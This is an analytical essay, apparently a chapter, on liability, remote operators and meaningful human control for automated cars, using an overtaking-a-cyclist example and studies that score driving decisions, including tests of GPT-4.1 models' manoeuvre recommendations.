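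China's draft is simpler and makes the maker or importer answer for violations whether or not somebody is in the driver's seat. That company usually has the best access to the data, so it is sensible to make it prove its innocence. The rule works less well if the carmaker bought its driving software from another company, or if a taxi firm runs the cars and gives them instructions. The carmaker would then answer for behaviour it might be unable to explain or correct. The chapter doesn't mention remote staff.

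The draft also treats violations and injuries separately. Insurance pays for an injury first. If a pedestrian is blameless, the "motor vehicle party" must cover the rest of her losses, but if that party was not at fault, it pays no more than 10%. The article was written for cars with drivers and doesn't specify whether the party is the owner or the maker when the car was driving itself. The draft does make makers liable for crashes caused by defective products, but someone would first have to establish the defect.

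California's new rules, which its regulator announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), address a more practical problem. A police officer who stops an empty taxi has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, the officer has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the maker. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The maker has 72 hours to send it to the regulator, or 24 if the officer thought the driving might have injured someone.

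The memo mentions no fine. The regulator investigates, decides what the maker has to fix, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the maker's permit if it can't fix the problem, according to a department statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026). The risk of losing a permit is probably a stronger incentive than a fine. A company with thousands of taxis could treat a few hundred dollars as a running cost, but it can't ignore losing access to a city. A notice also goes to people who can change the software for every car. But the process has a weakness, because the regulator relies on the maker to forward complaints about itself, although a maker that doesn't forward them also risks its permit.

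### Driving, advising and supervising from a distance

A driverless taxi usually has people behind it, and they do different jobs:

- Remote driving: a person somewhere else steers, brakes and accelerates.
- Remote assistance: the car asks for help, a person advises it, and the car still does the driving.
- Fleet supervision: staff oversee many cars at once, deal with crashes and the police, and can send cars away from an area.

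A person's role affects what they can fairly be held responsible for. A remote driver can cause a crash by reacting late, and a remote assistant can cause one by misreading a scene. A fleet supervisor may never see the car that crashes, but she could have contributed to the crash by leaving the car on a flooded road.

Germany has separate rules for two of these jobs. The technical supervisor mostly gives remote assistance, while a 2025 ordinance allows a person to take control of a vehicle remotely. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (2021), Martinho and colleagues reviewed official reports by companies with permits to test in California and found that the companies differed on how much authority to give remote operators.

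The best recent evidence is in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey. In February 2026, Markey wrote to seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) with 14 questions about their remote staff. The report is a critic's account, and at times it treats any human help as proof that the cars are not really autonomous, but its factual findings come mostly from the companies' own answers.

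Nearly all the companies stressed that their remote staff advise but don't drive. Tesla is the clear exception, since its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo told the senator it has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis. Half of its agents are in Arizona and Michigan, and half are in the Philippines. An American team handles collisions, the police and towing.

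Those numbers show how little of the driving the agents can be doing. If all 3,000 cars were on the road, each could get at most

70 × 60 minutes / 3,000 = 1.4 minutes

of an agent's time per hour. So Waymo's cars must do nearly all the driving without help. The same figure shows why it would be unfair to hold agents responsible for watching the cars, because each has about 43 of them. It also suggests that cars would have to queue for help if a storm or a power cut confused several hundred at once.

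All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Markey is right that the public should know, but the rate alone would be hard to interpret. A car that requests help 20 times a day may be less capable than one that requests it twice, or it may be programmed to request help at a lower level of uncertainty. It would be more useful to know how often the advice was wrong, how often the car rejected it, and how long the car waited. The companies could publish this without revealing much about their software.

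### Delays, licences and a school bus

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the person. The companies gave these average figures for one direction:

| Company | Average one-way latency | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | |
| Nuro | 200 ms | |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | |

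Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla provided neither an average nor a worst case.

Waymo argued that the network matters more than the distance, but its signals take two-thirds longer to reach its agents abroad, which Markey's office regards as a serious risk. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.1 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.5 metres in 250, so the delay would matter to someone trying to steer it. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters to an agent advising a stopped car, because she needs several seconds to understand the scene. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. On that evidence, the lack of figures from Tesla is more worrying than Waymo's delays, because Tesla's staff can drive its cars remotely.

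Waymo's agents abroad need a local driving licence but not an American one. At the other companies, remote staff hold American licences, apart from a few at Motional who can't get one because of a disability. A licence is a modest requirement, and it seems reasonable to ask someone advising cars in Phoenix to show they know the traffic rules there. But an ordinary driving test doesn't check whether a person can interpret a street through a car's cameras, which is most of the job. A test designed for remote staff would be better than requiring the licence alone.

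The companies mainly replied that bad advice can't do much harm, because the car makes the final decision. Zoox said its taxi would not act on guidance that was out of date and unsafe, and Waymo said its system can reject suggestions. Several companies added that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach anyone in time. This is close to what German law requires, and in many cases it should work. If an agent tells a car to go and a pedestrian then steps out, the car can stop.

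Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent before it passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The findings he cites don't settle either question.

The case shows a weakness in the companies' reply that a licensed agent and a perfect connection would not fix. A car requests help when it can't interpret a scene, so it may also be unable to detect a wrong answer. It can check advice against things it detects reliably, such as a person in its path, but it can't reliably check advice about whatever it failed to interpret. The agent's answer may then determine what the car does, even if the company calls it a suggestion.

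That gives the agent more authority than her job title implies, perhaps without the knowledge she needs. If a child had been hurt, she would have been easy to blame, much like a safety driver, though she may have been on another continent. She should answer for carelessness, such as approving a manoeuvre without looking at the video, but the company should answer for how many cars she handles, what she can see, how it trained her and whether one mistaken reply can send a car past a school bus. It could, for instance, require a second agent's approval whenever a bus might be involved.

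Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry's remote operations. His office also promised a bill with standards for location, latency, qualifications and reporting, according to Capitol Releases (2026). The reporting rules would probably be the most valuable, because without them nobody outside the companies could tell which of the other standards prevent crashes.

California has regulated some aspects of fleet supervision. Makers must give the emergency services a plan for dealing with their cars, including how to move one off the road. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), when officials send an emergency message about an area, the maker has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and stay away. Particle.news' *California Will Let Police Ticket Driverless Cars Starting July 1* (2026) reports that a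 hotline must also connect emergency workers to a human operator within 30 seconds, and that the cars must allow two-way conversation.

These rules give supervisors clear duties, enough authority to carry them out and enough time to respond to a fire or a flood. But they are too slow for emergencies at high speed, because a taxi travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds and 3.5 kilometres in two minutes. The officer who swerved in front of a Waymo on Interstate 280 in November did not have time to wait for someone to answer the phone.

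## What the four perspectives require of a car's design

A law can name the company that answers for a taxi, but engineers still have to build a taxi that people can control. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that such a system needs:

1. It has an explicit domain of morally acceptable use and stays inside it.
2. The people and the software have compatible understandings of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits.
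3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the software does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

They consider the properties necessary but not sufficient, and they don't specify how much of each is enough. Their proposal covers AI systems in general, including hiring software, so most of the features in this table are applications of their ideas to cars rather than their own recommendations.

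| Property | Supervised car | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Domain of acceptable use | Refuses to switch on outside the roads and weather it was built for | Stays out of areas that officials have closed |
| Compatible understanding | Shows who is steering and what it will do next; a camera checks whether the driver is watching | Signals its intentions to people outside; shows remote staff what it has and hasn't detected |
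| Ability and authority | Warns early, yields to the driver's steering, and stops safely if nobody responds | Stops safely by itself; enough staff to help, with the power to halt the fleet |
| Links to people | Records its mode, its warnings and the driver's actions | Records its software version, any remote advice and who approved each |

### From properties to features

An ordinary operational design domain covers the conditions in which a system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it ought to work. People can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but they ought to use it on nails. If George McGee's car had enforced such a domain, Autopilot would not have switched on where he crashed in Key Largo. Calvert, Johnsen and George give a simpler example in *Automated Vehicles*: if a car's sensors work poorly in low light, its makers can restrict it to daylight.

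Some aircraft have "envelope protection" software that stops pilots from giving commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range. A car could similarly enforce a minimum passing distance of 1.5 metres, but it couldn't enforce a rule against intimidating cyclists, because nobody can define exactly when that happens. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that moral limits will stay blurred, and want people to decide when a system may depart from them.

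The second property matters most when control passes between the car and the driver. If the driver thinks the car is steering after it has returned control to her, nobody is steering. It helps if the car clearly displays its current mode and announces a manoeuvre a few seconds beforehand. Warnings also have to be easy to understand. Calvert and colleagues report that operators of ships' automatic positioning systems described the work as "99% boredom and 1% panic", because so many alarms sounded at once when something went wrong.

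Engineers also have to decide how much the software should estimate about people outside the car. A pedestrian's position and path may be enough, or the software could also estimate her intentions and age. Estimating her intentions would help the car give way earlier. Her age could help too, since children are less predictable, but an age estimate would also let the software rank victims by age, which the German ethics commission prohibited.

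The third property comes with a rule of thumb:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A person's authority over a car should not exceed her ability to use it, and her responsibility should not exceed her authority. A supervising driver has full authority because she can brake whenever she likes, but she becomes less able to use it as her attention fades. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds and 720 metres in 26. A warning timed for the average driver will come too late for the slowest, so the car also needs a way to stop safely when nobody responds.

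Steering that yields to a moderate push gives the driver authority she can use immediately. In George and colleagues' simulator, sharing the steering with the car made drivers feel more in control. But some steering assistance leads people to drive faster, so it is worth testing how drivers behave with a feature after the novelty has worn off.

One of the propositions attached to Suryana's 2026 dissertation holds that the only way to keep people feeling responsible during automated driving is to make them always perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. "Only" is probably too strong, but if the proposition is even roughly right, carmakers have a problem, because customers pay for a car that feels safe. A car could tell its driver when its detection is uncertain, such as when it detects a cyclist only intermittently. Inventing hazards would be a bad idea, because drivers would soon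 learn to ignore the warnings.

The fourth property requires links in both directions. An engineer who reduces the passing distance from 1.5 metres to 1.2 should know at the time that she is responsible for that decision. If a taxi later clips a cyclist, investigators should be able to trace the crash back to her decision and her reasons for it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. Investigators should also be able to read a car's records without the maker's help, whereas the victims' lawyers in the Key Largo case needed a hacker to do so.

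Records have limits as evidence of control. Suryana concludes that data on people's driving can capture some aspects of tracking, but that tracing can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A recorder can show that a driver braked late, but not whether she had understood what the car was likely to miss. Someone has to ask drivers what they understand, preferably before a crash happens.

### A car that learns when to overtake

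The features described so far are mostly limits and warnings. Building tracking into software is harder, because the car has to respond to reasons when it chooses a manoeuvre.

Calvert and Mecacci (2020) made an early attempt in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*. They simulated a level 4 car that met a cyclist 200 times on a city street. The cyclist rode at about 14 km/h and weaved from side to side, partly at random. The car had up to a minute to decide when to overtake, and it did not reassess that decision once it had started.

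The car weighs two reasons, each scored from 0 to 1. The safety score rises with the room the car has on both sides, relative to its speed. The time score starts high and drops as the car waits, because the wish for a quick journey is being met less and less well. The car overtakes when

2 × K × C × safety > time

K stands for knowledge, which grows with every encounter, and C for capability, which falls if many encounters go badly. Suppose the safety score is 0.5. On the first encounter, K is 0.4 and C is 1, so the left side is 0.4 and the car waits until the time score drops below 0.4. Later, when K and C are both 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the car goes much sooner.

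An encounter counted as bad if the cyclist moved into the car's path during the manoeuvre, so that they would have collided unless the car took evasive action. After each bad encounter, the car aimed to leave one more centimetre of room. Bad encounters became rarer over the 200 runs, the car needed less time to decide, and its overall score for meaningful human control rose.

Part of that rise is built into the formula, because K goes up after every encounter, including those in which the car would have hit the cyclist. Under the decision rule, a more experienced car will also accept a lower safety score for the same delay. The overall score adds tracking to tracing, so a car could make up for being poorly understood by saving its passengers time, even though the theory requires both conditions.

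Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge most of this. They describe the sum and many of the parameters as arbitrary, and present the model as a demonstration that others should improve. They also left out the law and social norms as too complex. This makes the problem much easier, since the cyclist case is difficult largely because of the solid line.

### Scoring a path against people's reasons

Later models include the line. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) adds a supervisor to ordinary planning software. In simulation, the car without the supervisor stayed behind the cyclist and reached its destination in 35 seconds. With the supervisor, it overtook the cyclist and arrived in 18 seconds, but it briefly broke the traffic rule and came close to the cyclist.

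Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, developed a method for choosing between several paths. If each person has one reason, the score of path T is

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ × Fᵢ(T)

Fᵢ(T) measures from 0 to 1 how well the path satisfies person i's reason, averaged over the whole path. The weight wᵢ is the importance given to that person, and the weights add up to 1. B(w) is a penalty for unequal weights. (If a person has several reasons, Fᵢ is their weighted average.)

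The model includes three people. The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver doesn't want to wait long, and the cyclist wants neither a car that comes too close nor one that follows her for too long. With invented values for F, three paths might compare like this:

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Cyclist at 0.6 | Policymaker at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
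| Overtake with a small gap | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 | **0.80** | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | **0.83** | 0.69 |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 | **0.82** |

The last three columns give the weighted sums before the penalty. Where one person has a weight of 0.6, the other two have 0.2 each. Each set of weights has a different winner.

The researchers' own simulation gave a similar result. They compared four paths for a car encountering a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on an otherwise empty rural road. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which path scored highest.

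A designer should worry that the car satisfied everyone best by squeezing past the cyclist. One likely cause is the way the model scores her reason. A metre inside her safe distance counts the same as a second of following beyond her limit, since each multiplies her score at that moment by about 0.82. The model also averages her score over the whole path, which hides brief dangers that a real cyclist would not discount. If a car passes one metre too close for 2 seconds of a 20-second path, her average drops by only about 0.02.

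The penalty doesn't help her either. With equal weights as the ideal, it simplifies to

B(w) = (1 − √Σᵢ(wᵢ − 1/n)²) × n × minᵢ wᵢ

where n is the number of people. It equals 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when anyone has no weight at all. For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the formula gives about 0.40 (the paper prints 0.487). But B is the same for every path, so it can't change which path wins. It only discourages designers from choosing unequal weights in the first place, and unequal weights may be right if one person risks an injury and another only a delay.

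Suryana and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights, and they warn that a police officer might treat crossing the line as illegal rather than as a matter of degree. The method may be most useful for inferring a car's weights from its behaviour. If a company's taxis keep passing cyclists closely, a regulator could work out which weights would lead to that choice and ask the company to defend them, without seeing its source code.

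### Whether reasons change a model's decision

Some newer driving software has no separate planning stage whose options an outsider could score. One example is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Given an image of a road scene, it can recommend a manoeuvre and explain why, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached the recommendation.

Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, therefore tested the recommendations themselves. They gave three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a scene in which a car has spent 24 seconds behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines and no other traffic. Each model received the scene with and without a list of the 13 kinds of human reason from the earlier expert interviews. The list came with an instruction to put avoiding physical harm first. The table shows how often each model chose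 to overtake in 30 attempts.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, thinking step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, exploring both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

No model ever overtook without the reasons, even when told to think step by step. The largest model always overtook when given them. The reasons clearly affected the decision, at least in the two larger models, but the models always received all 13 reasons together, so the test can't show which ones mattered.

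The researchers then added an oncoming vehicle and varied the circumstances, using only the largest model and the instruction to explore both options. They ran each of 120 combinations 30 times and estimated how much each circumstance changed the chance of overtaking. The baseline was a gap of 1.7 seconds to the oncoming vehicle, nobody behind, no hurry, a short wait and no limit on the length of the explanation.

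| Change from the starting point | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Gap of 8.5 seconds | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| Longer wait behind the cyclist | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

In the actual runs, the model hardly ever overtook with a gap of 1.7 seconds, so the first figure is probably too high. The response to the gap is in the right direction. The response to a hurried passenger is odd, because a meeting shouldn't make the car more likely to stay behind, even if it is a poor reason to cross a solid line.

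The last row is the most troubling. In one comparison with an 8.5-second gap, the model chose to overtake in 28 of 30 attempts when it could give a long explanation and in none when it had to be brief, although the length of an explanation has nothing to do with whether overtaking is safe. The longer answers also took almost 20 seconds on average, by which time the traffic would have changed completely.

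The standard for a good answer is also a problem. Suryana and colleagues took overtaking as the experts' recommendation and chose the instructions that produced it most reliably. But only some of the 18 experts had recommended anything, and the lane they saw was empty. The experts never said that the car should overtake with a vehicle coming towards it, so overtaking 28 times out of 30 is not obviously a success.

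The researchers left out GPT-5.2 because of cost and limited access, so the models they tested were already dated at the time. A newer model might do better, and anyone can repeat the test on one. The researchers also connected the model to a driving simulator, using brief explanations. It overtook on an empty road and stayed behind when something was coming, as most careful drivers would.

All of these methods concentrate on choosing a manoeuvre, but Suryana also proposes that tracking has to run through every part of the software, from perception to control. A car that scores paths perfectly can still pass too closely if it has misjudged where the cyclist is.

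### The cyclist from four perspectives

Suppose the cyclist is riding at 13 km/h on a road where cars may do 50, with a solid centre line. Following her for 500 metres costs the passengers about 100 seconds. Suppose also that engineers expect these injuries per million such encounters (the numbers are invented):

| Manoeuvre | Cyclists injured | People in vehicles injured | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
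| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 100 seconds |
| Cross the line and pass widely | 2 | 3 | None |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 20 | 0 | None |

From the perspective of risk, squeezing past is the worst choice by far. If only injuries counted, the car should stay behind, whether the rule is to minimise total harm or to protect the worst-off person. But a rule that gave no weight to people's time would rule out most driving. Crossing the line a million times would save nearly 28,000 hours and cause three more injuries, or about 9,000 hours saved for each additional injury. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this trade-off is acceptable, but a designer should at least know the figure.

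The figure also depends on what the car can detect. If overtaking takes five seconds and an oncoming vehicle is also doing 50 km/h, the car needs about 140 metres of clear road, plus a margin. It should wait before a bend, even if the average looks good.

Partiality is more dangerous in this case than it first appears, because a car that served only its passengers would always squeeze past the cyclist. Doing so saves the passengers time and keeps them out of the oncoming lane. But the arguments for favouring passengers were about protecting them from injury, and they are much weaker when the passengers would only be late. Even a company that gives its customers' safety extra weight has no good argument for endangering a cyclist to save them 100 seconds.

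In value sensitive design, the designer starts by asking the cyclist what matters to her. She may well dislike a car close behind her more than one that passes wide. If so, the car could follow at 25 metres instead of 10, which would reduce her stress and remove part of the reason to overtake. The designer should also ask the road authority why it painted the line, because a line that marks a hidden dip deserves more respect than one left over from an old junction.

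Meaningful human control also requires the car to give her more room if she wobbles, and to respond if the authority changes the marking. Somebody must have approved the passing distance and be able to explain it. In a supervised car, the driver also needs enough warning to stop the car before it pulls out. Under the two-rule algorithm for tracking, the car would stay behind, because the law takes priority over the passengers' plans.

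All four perspectives count against squeezing past, except for a form of partiality that is hard to defend. They all allow the car to hang back while it waits. They disagree mainly about crossing the line. Some of that disagreement is about facts, such as how far the car can see, and some is about how much the passengers' time and the law should count.

### Who settles the conflicts

| Conflict | Options | Who should decide |
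|---|---|---|
| Passengers' time against the cyclist's safety | Weigh one against the other, or set a minimum gap that no delay can override | The regulator, after consulting cyclists; companies may leave more room |
| The solid line against a safe overtaking manoeuvre | Always wait, allow an exception, or ask a human each time | The legislature or road authority |
| Useful records against privacy | Keep everything, or only the moments around an incident | The legislature |
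| Easy override against safety | Always obey the driver, resist her, or block her | The regulator, for all makers |

For the first conflict, making a minimum gap one of Thornton's unbreakable rules seems better than using weights alone, because no delay could then justify a closer pass. In the example of the three paths, this rule would exclude the path with the small gap, whatever the weights. That would leave passing widely or staying behind, and the choice between them mostly depends on the solid line.

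A company shouldn't decide whether its cars may cross the line, because the line may mark a danger that the cars can't detect. Calvert and colleagues suggest that a traffic control centre could let a car cross when double-parked vehicles block the lane. That works for a stationary obstruction, but with a moving cyclist, the gap in the traffic may have closed before anyone replies. A general exception would be more practical, such as the British one that lets drivers cross to pass cyclists travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h), which would cover this cyclist. The exception could require a minimum distance of clear road, which a car can check more consistently than most people do.

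The conflict over records is easier to resolve. Tracing requires evidence of what the driver and the car were doing, but not hours of video of the driver. A car could keep records from the half minute before a crash, a forced override or a failed takeover and delete the rest. Companies have an interest in keeping data they can sell and deleting data that incriminates them, so the law should specify what they keep and who may see it.

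Override is the hardest of the four, because the driver's intervention sometimes prevents danger and sometimes causes it. If the car always obeys the impatient driver whom Suryana and colleagues' experts imagined, she can squeeze past the cyclist. But a car that can block her may also do so when it has wrongly detected a cyclist and a lorry is approaching fast from behind.

A sensible compromise would treat the controls differently. Braking and steering should always work, with no more than light resistance in the steering. The accelerator could respond more weakly when the car detects someone close ahead, and the driver could restore full power with a second, deliberate press. Calvert and colleagues propose a similar design, in which the car asks "Are you sure that...?" before it goes ahead. A driver has time to answer that question behind a slow cyclist but not in an emergency, so the car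 should never ask for confirmation before letting someone brake.

Whatever the compromise, whoever has the authority to decide what the car does has to be responsible for the result. If the car prevents the driver from accelerating and somebody gets hurt as a result, the maker should be held responsible. If the car accelerates as soon as the driver presses the pedal, the driver will probably get most of the blame. Makers therefore have a reason to leave the accelerator unrestricted even where a restriction would save lives, so a regulator should set the limits.
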